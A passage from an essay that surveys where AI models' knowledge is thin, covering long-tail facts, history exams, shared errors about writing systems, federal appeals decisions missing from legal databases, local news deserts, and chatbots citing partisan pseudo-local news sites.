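Kandpal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered much better when there were many. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to answer questions about those facts well using only what they learned in training. Letting models retrieve relevant documents reduced the problem.

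Models have since become larger, which has helped. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, quiz questions with four possible answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 52 percent of the English questions right with 8 billion parameters and 63 percent with 70 billion. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the best commercial models probably know considerably more.

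The results also suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. The pin shows a mockingjay, the bird that gave its name to the third book in a best-selling series, so this is hardly a rare fact. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedic sources cover such details less systematically. Some models might also have done better in conversation, because the test compared the probabilities they gave to four possible answers and did not let them write a reply.

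In a small comparison of models with people, Mosolova and Seddah found that people's scores fell gradually as the questions on a topic got harder, while a model that was weak on a topic did badly on the easy questions too. Someone who answers an easy question about a town correctly from memory probably knows a few harder facts about it, and someone who gets it wrong will usually realise that the subject is unfamiliar. A model may lack information about the whole subject and still write fluently about it.

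A model can also produce a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite model answered 53 percent of the questions correctly in English and 43 percent of the same questions in Italian, although its training included Italian. So a record in the training set can still be of little use to someone who asks about it in a different language.

### What history exams can show

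If models learn less about regions with less text, they should do worse on questions about those regions' history. Hauser and colleagues tested this in 2024 with HiST-LLM, a set of four-choice questions from Seshat, a scholarly databank of facts about some 600 past societies. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The more advanced models were weakest on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. All the models tested are now long out of date.

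*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The papers have 112 questions, about half of them on Polish history, and each paper ends with an essay. The models received everything in Polish and answered each question three times. The researchers marked the answers by the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while students averaged 44.1 percent. Even the weakest model did better than about 94 percent of students.

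On the short questions, the top two models did about equally well on Polish and world history, while the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, third overall, got 97.6 percent on world history and 91.7 percent on Polish history. The best models have evidently learned what Polish schools expect their pupils to know. But Polish makes up more than 2 percent of Common Crawl, so this result is weak evidence about countries whose languages have a hundredth of that share.

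It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from missing facts. The Polish questions differ from the world ones and may be harder. One of the hardest was to identify which of three quoted documents came first. Several models identified the documents correctly but put them in the wrong order. Trzoss and colleagues think that on questions like this the models have most of the facts but fail to place evidence in its period. The essay scores barely differ between models. Some essay topics called for an argument against the given thesis, but essays that agreed with it still averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued as the examiners wanted. The exam papers and official answers are also online, so some models may have been trained on them.

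*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests specialist knowledge of the examination through which Chinese dynasties selected officials for over 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions, drawing on 125 works that include archival collections and recent articles in Chinese journals. They also wrote 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question, so that an answer earns credit for each point it gets right. One question asks how the Qing dynasty's entry inspections prevented cheating, and another type requires a policy essay in the style of the period that observes its taboos on certain characters. Gao and colleagues tested 18 models and report that even the best struggle, partly because the historians removed questions that were too easy. But the historians had also tried using language models to help write the reference answers, and gave up because the models misunderstood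 terms and institutions too often.

The results of the two exams are compatible, since models can do very well on textbook history and much less well on questions for which a historian needs specialist literature. But examiners can only set questions whose answers somebody has written down, and a fair school exam keeps to material repeated in textbooks and revision guides. Even the Chinese questions rest on published work. Exams leave out the contents of uncatalogued boxes because nobody could mark the answers. Exam scores therefore tend to overstate how much a model knows about the past in general. Tests on individual counties, which a later section covers, come closer to measuring knowledge of uncatalogued material.

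User ratings have a similar weakness. On Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 Arena conversations and found that 76.3 percent were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. A developer who relied on these votes could keep improving a model without learning that it knew little about Indonesia.

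### Four models with the same errors about writing

If models from different companies learn from much the same text, they should share some of its errors. Fukui tested this with 300 writing systems, living and extinct. Four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, each answered ten yes-or-no questions about every script, such as whether it runs from right to left or began as pictures. Their answers matched Fukui's database 74.5 to 81.5 percent of the time.

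On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four models disagreed with the database. In 137 of these cases, they attributed to a script a feature that the database records as absent, and 75 of those concerned whether people use the script for religion. For example, the models described Manchu, Mongolian and the Thaana script of the Maldives as religious, while the database classifies them as mainly administrative or secular. Fukui argues that four rival companies would not have introduced the same errors separately, so the fault must lie in the written record that all the models learned from. Outsiders have often described unfamiliar scripts as ancient and sacred, and the models repeat this stereotype.

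The models' errors overlap too much to be chance. If the models had erred independently at these accuracy rates, all four would have been wrong on only five or six questions. On the religion question alone, chance would produce at most about 16 shared errors, but there were 75. Using one of these models to check another would have caught none of those errors.

The study's weak point is the database it uses as an answer key. Fukui built it with help from Claude and concedes that the religion entries are open to dispute. Buddhists copied sutras in Mongolian and Manchu, so a model that answers yes to "used for religion" is arguably right. Fukui removed that question and found that the models still made similar errors on the other nine. But several of the 97 shared errors that remained are also doubtful. The database lists Japanese hiragana as having no diacritics, although two small strokes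 turn *ka* into *ga*. It lists Arabic the same way, although Arabic has optional vowel marks. Where the database is wrong, four models that answer correctly will all be marked as making the same mistake. Until specialists recode the database without seeing the models' answers, nobody can tell how many of the 172 errors are real.

Even real shared errors could have other causes. All four models got the same wording. A general tendency to say yes would produce many false attributions, though Claude leaned towards no on one of the questions about direction. Companies may also train models on text written by other models, which would spread errors between them. Fukui measured how much text exists in various scripts but didn't check how the training texts describe those scripts. Counting those descriptions would be a more direct test. Researchers could also give the models a reliable account of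 a script and see whether the errors disappear.

A model's stereotype of Manchu as a sacred script could come from its training text without reflecting the written record as a whole. Qing officials wrote government papers in Manchu for more than two centuries, and many of those papers survive. The model may have learned the stereotype from outsiders' descriptions because the officials' papers were missing from its training data or included only as images.

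## Court decisions that never enter legal databases

Many of the gaps described so far come from age, handwriting or unfamiliar scripts, but even court decisions saved as PDF files in 2017 can be missing from legal databases. US federal courts keep their public filings in an online system, yet the databases that lawyers and scholars search have lacked thousands of rulings because of how courts label and release them.

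### From a complaint to a database

When someone files a civil complaint in a US federal court, the clerk gives the case a number and opens a docket, a dated list of what the parties file and the judge decides. The documents go into PACER, the federal courts' records system, which charges 10 cents a page for most of them. PACER has no keyword search (McAlister, 2021, *Missing Decisions*), so a researcher can look up a ruling by case name or number but can't search for every ruling on pepper spray in prisons.

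Many lawsuits end without a ruling that explains the outcome. If the parties settle, the docket usually closes with a short dismissal, and the terms often stay private. Most of a trial judge's orders deal with routine matters such as deadlines, and only a few percent are fully reasoned opinions. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but a judge who tries a case alone often writes an opinion with findings of fact. *Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025) cites 2005 figures for state courts, where juries decided 98.7 percent of medical malpractice trials but only 3.5 percent of mortgage foreclosure trials. Malpractice cases still produce complaints and rulings on motions, but the trial itself may leave an AI system no reasoning to learn from.

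The losing side can appeal, and the appeal judges decide whether to publish their decision. In the federal courts, a published opinion binds lower courts and later cases, while an unpublished one settles only the case at hand, although lawyers may cite any issued since 2007 for its persuasive value. The term comes from the days of printed law reports and has long been misleading, because unpublished decisions can still be public. In 2001 the legal publisher West began printing a series of books of unpublished decisions. In the year to September 2017, the federal appeals courts published about 12 percent of their decisions.

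Courts don't choose that 12 percent at random. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) found that from 2008 to 2018, people who appealed without a lawyer were twelve times less likely to receive a published opinion than people who had one. Part of that difference probably reflects simpler or weaker cases. But Varsava (2024) held other relevant factors constant and still found that courts published opinions by male judges more often than those by female judges, and by white judges more often than by Black judges.

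Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law, the main commercial databases, collect decisions largely from the courts' free websites. They don't routinely pay PACER's fees, so a ruling available only on PACER usually doesn't appear in them.

### The missing appeals

For years, lawyers, scholars and the database companies themselves assumed that these databases held nearly every federal appeals decision, including the unpublished ones. Westlaw's staff told McAlister that about 300 unpublished decisions had been unavailable since 2006, and that all the courts had been supplying their unpublished decisions since 2013.

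McAlister checked this with an outside count, a count of records made independently of the collection being tested. The courts report each year how many appeals they decided on the merits rather than dismissed on procedural grounds. McAlister compared these totals with the number of entries in each database for the same twelve months. The table gives the Lexis figures for five of the twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits, and for all twelve combined.

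| Court | Decisions, year to Sept. 2017 | Lexis entries | Decisions, year to Sept. 2018 | Lexis entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | 904 | 493 | 760 | 334 |
| Fourth Circuit | 3,397 | 3,260 | 3,049 | 2,882 |
| Sixth Circuit | 3,616 | 1,957 | 3,121 | 3,957 |
| Ninth Circuit | 7,456 | 5,093 | 7,386 | 11,546 |
| D.C. Circuit | 481 | 917 | 553 | 980 |
| All twelve | 34,045 | 24,826 | 31,408 | 33,528 |

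In the first year, each of the three databases had 27 to 28 percent fewer entries than the courts had decisions. In eight of the twelve circuits, Lexis had at least 25 percent fewer entries than decisions. The true gap was larger, because the entries included duplicates and procedural orders that the courts' totals left out. These extra entries explain how the D.C. Circuit, which posts all its judgments for free, could have nearly twice as many entries as decisions.

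In the second year, Lexis lacked at least 3,655 of the 31,408 decisions, or 12 percent, even though it had more entries than the courts had decisions. That minimum comes from adding up the shortfalls court by court, since extra entries from the Ninth Circuit don't make up for missing decisions from the First. Westlaw had 22 percent fewer entries than there were decisions. All these figures come from searches in 2019, and the companies may have filled some gaps since.

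To find out how decisions go missing, McAlister spent about $82 in PACER fees on a list of one year's First Circuit judgments and related records. The court hears appeals from most of New England and Puerto Rico. A 2002 law requires courts to post their "written opinions" online for free, but the First Circuit posts only the decisions it issues as "opinions". Decisions it issues only as "judgments" stay on PACER. McAlister found 871 decisions on the merits. All 361 that had a free opinion were in all three databases, but only 45 of the other 510 were. The judges who hear an appeal choose the label, perhaps without knowing that it largely determines whether people can find the decision in a database.

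Many of the missing decisions appear to have substance, which makes the gap more important. McAlister concedes that rulings without reasons, immigration appeals, and requests for special permission or relief could together account for the whole gap nationally, but the First Circuit evidence suggests otherwise. Of 625 ordinary appeals there, 253 were missing from all three databases. None of the 253 was a one-word ruling, and about 80 percent cited earlier cases. McAlister argues that at least 70 percent have some value as precedent, which may be generous, since half of them run to 140 words or fewer.

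A few of the missing decisions have value. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, alleged that an officer repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat in leg and arm restraints just after knee surgery. A lower court had ruled that the officer was immune from the lawsuit. The First Circuit overturned that ruling in 2017, relying on cases from other circuits, which suggests that it had few of its own to cite. *Jones v. Gelb* was in none of the three databases, so another prisoner's lawyer would have been unlikely to find it.

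The missing decisions are also unrepresentative of the court's work. People without lawyers brought 49 percent of the missing appeals, compared with 32 percent of all cases the First Circuit closed that year. Criminal appeals made up 67 percent of the missing decisions and 32 percent of all decisions on the merits. The second comparison may exaggerate the difference, because McAlister counted prisoners' motions to vacate their sentences as criminal appeals, while the court statistics may classify them separately.

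### How CourtListener can hold 99 percent

Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* reports that CourtListener, the organisation's free database, has more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts and covers more than 99 percent of the precedential case law published in the United States.

The 99 percent figure for CourtListener and McAlister's figure can both be right, because they are shares of different totals. The courts published about 4,100 of the 34,045 appeals decisions in the year to September 2017. A database that held 99 percent of the published decisions and nothing else would cover only 12 percent of all the decisions. The 99 percent figure doesn't measure how many of the other 30,000 CourtListener holds. Coverage of published precedent is the right measure for someone who wants to know what rule binds a court, but someone studying how the courts usually treat prisoners'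 complaints needs the other 30,000 as well.

Free Law Project also runs the RECAP Archive to address the PACER problem. More than 30,000 people have installed a browser extension that sends the archive a copy of whatever they buy from PACER. The archive now covers nearly every federal case, with hundreds of millions of docket entries but only millions of documents. For many rulings, it may show that a judge granted a motion but lack the text that explains why. The documents people buy probably overrepresent cases that already interest lawyers, journalists or researchers, so a prisoner's unnoticed appeal could easily be missing here too.

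### Why visible cases give the wrong win rate

None of the First Circuit's 253 missing decisions was an outright reversal, so all the outright reversals among the 625 appeals were in the 372 decisions that at least one database held. A reversal rate calculated from those 372 would be 1.7 times the true rate (625 divided by 372). A chatbot that based its answer on the same decisions would make an appeal sound more promising than it is.

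Trial courts have more rulings that can be missing from databases. In *Mapping the Iceberg* (2020), Boyd, Kim and Schlanger compared what researchers see of federal trial courts in published opinions, on Westlaw or Lexis, and in PACER's fuller records. They found that the courts' work looked different depending on the source.

In *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, Reinert (2019) examined a common type of ruling, on motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim. In these motions, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. Reinert found that Westlaw and Lexis overrepresent certain kinds of decisions, court districts and types of case. The Federal Judicial Center's *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, which compared 23 districts in 2006 and 2010, guarded against this bias by also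 assessing orders that weren't in Westlaw and similar databases.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose judges rule on 1,000 of these motions and grant exactly half. A grant can end the case and lead to an appeal, so judges explain 60 percent of their grants in opinions that reach a database. A denial lets the case continue, so they explain only 20 percent of their denials that way. The database will hold 300 grants and 100 denials. An AI system that counts them correctly will report that defendants win 75 percent of the time, when they win 50 percent.

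Even a database of every ruling would be a poor guide to disputes in general. Priest and Klein argued in 1984 that litigated disputes are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. If a landlord has plainly kept a deposit without cause, both sides can predict the result, and the landlord will often pay to avoid legal costs. The cases left for trial tend to be close. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, recall Priest and Klein's more controversial prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials whatever the legal standard is. To the extent that this holds, a 50 percent win rate for tenants at trial is very little evidence of whether the law favours tenants. A tenant who asks a chatbot about the odds needs to know how similar disputes settled, but settlement terms are mostly private.

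### How legal rules shape AI training data

Court opinions make up a significant part of the Pile, a well-known training dataset. Patents are the largest component of Google's C4, another dataset used to train many language models. AI developers like legal material because it is free, plentiful and well organised. Freilich argues that legal rules therefore help determine what AI learns, even when the people who made them weren't thinking about data.

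The right to a jury is one such rule. In federal civil cases, it depends largely on whether the plaintiff wants money or another remedy, such as an order that the defendant stop doing something. Jurisdiction rules, which determine which court may hear a case, are another example. They are partly meant to protect people from bias in another state's courts, but they also affect whether a ruling ends up online, because Google Scholar covers every federal trial court but only some states' lower courts. A dispute between two neighbours will usually go to a state court, while a similar dispute across a state line may qualify for a federal one.

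Freilich finds the same pattern outside the courts. Public companies have to file important contracts with the securities regulator, and these filings are the largest public source of contracts for training drafting software. Software trained on them may do badly on a small shop's lease. Property sales are public records but leases usually aren't, so researchers know much more about foreclosures than about evictions. One child-welfare algorithm used data on whether parents were receiving mental health treatment. The government had that data only for treatment it had paid for, so the algorithm's results depended partly on parents' income.

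Records that happen to become public are sometimes useful. When regulators investigated the energy company Enron, they released hundreds of thousands of its documents, mostly emails. Computer scientists used the emails to develop fraud detection and automatic filing, and later the software lawyers use to sort evidence.

In the child-welfare case, a gap in the data affected particular decisions. The effect of such gaps on language models is less certain. Freilich's examples show that legal rules skew the available text, but a model also learns about medical malpractice from textbooks, news reports and law firms' websites. Researchers would have to test the model's answers to find out how much the missing jury reasoning affects them.

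### Tests of legal AI by court and country

The best-known test by level of court dates from 2024, when Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots about US federal cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4 gave false answers 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time. The models did worst on cases from district courts, the lowest and most local level. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) attributes this to training data, since most cases never reach the Supreme Court and are therefore less likely to appear in it. Current models are far better overall, but they may still do worse on district court cases than on those from higher courts.

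In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit so that each could have come from anywhere, then asked three models from late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the 900 answers by looking up the cited laws. When asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the final court date, one model cited a section that it described as allowing an arrest warrant, but the real section deals with offenders whose parole or correction orders have been revoked. The rate of false answers varied significantly between cities. All three cities are large and English-speaking, and the answers mostly concerned legislation, so differences could well be greater for smaller places, other languages and court decisions.

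*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) measured errors about legislation and court decisions separately. An annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays. The models got 14.8 percent of the mentions of laws wrong and 66.9 percent of the mentions of precedents. Far more pages quote a country's main statutes than quote any one judgment, which would explain much of the difference. Precedents may also be harder to cite correctly. The models included o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, so newer ones may well do better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests separately whether models can recognise a correct answer and whether they can write one.

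A search tool can supply a judgment's text only if its database contains that judgment. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right authority is absent. Each test item is a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the legal point for which the court cited that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct point with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models still picked a wrong point in 38 to 86 percent of those items.

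Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option and don't write text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong point in 30 percent of the altered items. But it also answered "none" in 26 percent of the items where the right point was present, while every language model did so in fewer than 8 percent. All six language models were small or inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at a low level, so the leading models may do better. Still, the result suggests that if a lawyer asks for a First Circuit ruling on pepper spray and the database lacks *Jones*, the model may cite the nearest ruling the search returns as if it answered the question.

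A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support.

None of these tests compares countries that put most of their judgments online with countries that put up few, so the effect of missing judgments on AI answers remains unmeasured. That comparison would be hard because researchers would need the missing judgments to mark the answers, and because the countries would differ in many other ways. Researchers could more easily start with the First Circuit, asking current models about McAlister's 253 missing decisions and about decisions of similar length, subject and date that the databases do hold. The court and the law would be the same for both groups, so a difference in accuracy would probably come from whether the decisions were available.

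## Places with little written about them online

Anyone can buy the First Circuit's missing rulings from PACER, but evidence about small places is often harder to recover because nobody wrote it down. If forty people object to a quarry at a county meeting and no reporter attends, the minutes may record only that the board approved the permit four to one.

### Why local evidence is thin

Newspapers have traditionally done most local reporting in the United States, and they are closing quickly. About 5,400 remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 closed. Researchers at Northwestern University, which runs the initiative, now count 238 counties with no news source of their own, 26 more than a year earlier. Another 1,524 counties had only one in 2025, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers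 Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025). New outlets are mostly digital, and only 75 opened in the past year.

Even a county with a newspaper can get little coverage. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, told the Local News Initiative that in the outlying counties "no one's getting there routinely". Britain has similar problems. The *Tameside Reporter*, near Manchester, ended its print edition after 171 years (Brooker, 2026, *Local newspaper where Harold Evans began closes after 171 years in print*). *Is local news actually hollowing out?* (Kunova, 2026) describes a six-year study which found that original local reporting is declining at Reach, the country's biggest local newspaper group.

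Someone could still scan a closed newspaper's old issues from microfilm or bound volumes, but no scanning programme can supply reports of council meetings held after the newspaper closed.

Official minutes only partly make up for this. They usually list motions and votes and leave out most of what people said. Some councils post them only as page images, and others keep them only on paper. When a newspaper does cover a meeting, the article may be behind a paywall that chatbots can't get past, or on a site that blocks crawlers. Residents also know many things they have no reason to write down, such as which bridge floods first.

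### What models know about American counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 of the more than 3,000 US counties. Of these, 6,120 come from the census and other public statistics. Half of them ask for a number, such as the percentage of a county's cropland that farmers fertilized in 2022, and half compare two counties. Another 4,662 questions come from local news articles of 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 from local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and Reddit questions under instructions to ask for a single checkable fact, such as which consulting firm a city had hired to review its zoning.

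A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2 percent of the true figure. A small OpenAI model marked the other answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 96 percent of a sample of 200. The researchers describe 13 models, but two are repeat runs with web search switched on, so they tested 11 different models. The table leaves out four of the five versions of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model. Those four got 22.9 to 28.0 percent of the non-numerical questions right and at most 4.9 percent of the numerical ones.

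| Model | Non-numerical: right | Non-numerical: answered | Numerical: right | Numerical: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 91.7% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | 100% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 100% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
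| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 92.9% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 99.6% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3% | 99.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |

The models rarely declined to answer. Without search, each answered at least 99 percent of the non-numerical questions, although the best got barely half right. Only GPT-4o declined to answer most of the numerical questions. GPT-4.1, which came out eight months after that version of GPT-4o, answered all of them and got the same 6.2 percent right. If the researchers counted a refusal as a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 gave more false numbers than GPT-4o without getting any more questions right.

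Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the non-numerical questions by 4.3 points, not the 13.6 the paper reports for Gemini. The paper's figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8) to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it (43.2). The reported 5.3-point gain on numerical questions comes from the same mismatched comparison, and the true change is zero. For GPT-4.1, the researchers did compare the same model with and without search. Search lowered its score by 11.4 points on the non-numerical questions and raised it by 9.3 on the numerical ones.

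Search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than its 4.3-point gain suggests, because it also led the model to decline more questions. Without search, Gemini answered every non-numerical question and got 47.5 percent wrong. With search, it declined 8.3 percent and got about 35 percent wrong, assuming again that refusals lowered its score. GPT-4.1 also declined more questions with search, but its share of wrong answers still rose from 53 to about 57 percent. The researchers suspect that it combined search results badly with what it had learned in training. Answers were also limited to 256 tokens, so a model that started by summarizing web pages could reach the limit before giving the fact.

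The numerical scores without search are less bad than they look, because few county officials could say from memory, to within 2 percent, how many residents have lived in the same home for more than five years. The scores with search are more worrying, because these figures are in public statistical tables and GPT-4.1 failed to give the right one 84.5 percent of the time even with web access. Either the search didn't find the right table or the model didn't use it properly. The records were digital and open, so coverage was not the main problem.

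Gao and colleagues' results can't establish their conclusion that the models have fundamental architectural limitations rather than just a lack of knowledge. A model that never saw an article about a zoning contract will fail a question about it whatever its architecture. The researchers could have given each model the article and asked again. If scores had jumped, missing text would be the better explanation. Some of the Reddit questions probably also concern events after a model's knowledge cutoff, so the failures may depend more on when the events happened than on where.

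The benchmark probably overstates how well the models do on the places with the least text. The researchers drew the statistical questions from 681 counties with complete data on all 34 measures. News questions require a local outlet and Reddit questions require an active forum, so a county with neither can't have a question about its own council. Only about a fifth of the news and Reddit questions concern rural counties, based on subtraction from the published totals. The main results also pool all the counties, so they don't show how much worse the models do on rural ones.

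The newest of these models date from mid-2025, and current ones would almost certainly score higher because they are stronger and search more. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* reports that on August 8, 2026, the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose overnight from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, though ChatGPT may only have begun to disclose more of what it already did. More searching should help greatly with the census tables, but not with the quarry meeting, because there is no article to find.

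### When the council is the main source on itself

*AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports on a test by the firm Searchable of where chatbots get their information about British towns. Searchable put 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two Google search features that write answers. The questions covered subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. Searchable used 30,000 prompts for these 10,000 combinations, so it presumably ran each one three times. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3 percent of questions and local news for 0.9 percent. Police websites appeared in 95.9 percent of the chatbots' answers about crime.

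Searchable sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, so a finding that chatbots overlook local publishers is good for its business. Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cites local newspapers 21.2 percent of the time and national ones 18.8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 0.9 percent for local news. The larger figures may be shares of news citations only. The general finding that chatbots overlook local publishers is easier to believe than the exact number, since only one local title, *Wales Online*, was among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources, and it came 18th.

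An older test by a writer for Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, found a similar pattern, and the writer had less commercial interest in the result. Asked for news of three Florida cities, ChatGPT's then-new search feature linked to the *New York Post*, *People* magazine and property blogs, but not to the state's largest newspapers. This was one person's informal test, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since. One recent change might favour official sites, and so a council's own account. Searchable found that the share of ChatGPT's searches aimed at a single named website rose from 0.2 to 18 percent in August 2026, and that regulators and standards bodies then made up more of what it read.

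A council's own website is often the right place to look. The council is the best source for bin collection days, and its planning files may include residents' objections in full. A council page may also be no worse than a newspaper story that repeats the council's press release. But relying on it leaves things out when the council has something to defend. If the council closes a swimming pool, its website will give the closing date and the annual saving. A reporter might have found that the council put off repairs for six years, or that the saving leaves out the cost of taking schoolchildren to another pool.

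A chatbot that relies on the council's pages can state the saving accurately and still mislead, because all those pages depend on the same officials. The mill town's typed letters were skewed in a similar way. Police websites have a comparable slant. They carry appeals for witnesses and news of arrests, but a resident who wants to know whether officers respond to burglaries needs information gathered by someone outside the force. The user can see that a link leads to a council or police site, but won't know that an independent account is lacking unless the answer includes that information.

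### How partisan sites fill the gap

Where there is little independent reporting, anyone who publishes a few pages can supply much of what a search finds. For example, national newspapers may never have covered a state legislator's views on housing costs. If a website has a dozen articles about that legislator, it will closely match a question about those views, and a chatbot may have few other pages to use.

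Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT cited such sites before the November midterm elections. When NPR, the public radio network, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* describes itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). It is one of 37 connected websites that mostly promote Democrats, and NPR could not find out who runs them. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. Google's products avoided promoting them, so a chatbot can avoid citing bad local pages even when good ones are scarce.

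NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, ran a broader audit in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard's analysts put election questions to seven chatbots and collected 24 answers from each, 168 in total. They designed the questions around 12 partisan sites that look like local news, six on the left and six on the right. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 81 answers, or 48.2 percent. ChatGPT did so in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7, but the samples are too small to rank the five chatbots in between reliably. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text. Only one answer mentioned that a cited site was partisan.

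NewsGuard chose subjects that these sites cover, so the 48.2 percent rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about the problem. The more useful result is that the answers almost never included warnings, since the choice of questions can't easily explain that. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often, which suggests that volume may have determined which side filled the gap, though the audit didn't test that.

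Switching to an ordinary search engine may not protect users. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than pages of search results did, and they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. But journalists debunk false stories from foreign governments, while there may be nobody checking what the partisan sites publish about a county race.

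A chatbot also depends on local reporters to learn who is behind such sites. Two of the publications that Novaknown discusses, *The Alaska Independent* and *The Alaska Navigator*, appeared during Alaska's Senate race. The *Juneau Independent*, a real local outlet with no connection to the similarly named site, reported in August that American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent* and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. A chatbot that retrieved this report could warn its users. In a county without a newspaper, a similar site could open without anyone reporting who owns it.

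## Scientific findings that catalogues and search tools miss

Scientists write up far more of their work than county boards do, but much of it never reaches the people or programs that search for it. The effects are better measured in science than in archives or local news, largely because of systematic reviews, in which a team searches several databases for every study of a question and selects among them by fixed rules. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one average. Researchers can recalculate that average without one kind of study, such as those in Chinese, and see which way it moves.

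### Studies that nobody published

A trial that shows a clear benefit is more likely to be published in a journal than one that shows none, a pattern called publication bias. Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses* that leaving out unpublished results can make an average effect look too large.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and many small trials each measure this with a standard error of 2 points. A trial reaches statistical significance only if it finds a fall of more than about 3.9 points (1.96 × 2). About 17 percent of the trials will do so by luck, and they will report an average fall of 5 points. If journals publish all the significant trials and a fifth of the rest, the published average will be 3.2 points, which is 60 percent too high. An AI tool that found every published trial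 and averaged them correctly would still report 3.2 points.

Review teams know that search tools miss unpublished studies, but they seldom manage to include them. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examined 129 reviews relevant to children's health. The teams had looked for unpublished studies in 124 of these reviews, but only eight reviews included any. Unpublished studies made up 15 of the 780 studies in the sample.

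### Studies in other languages

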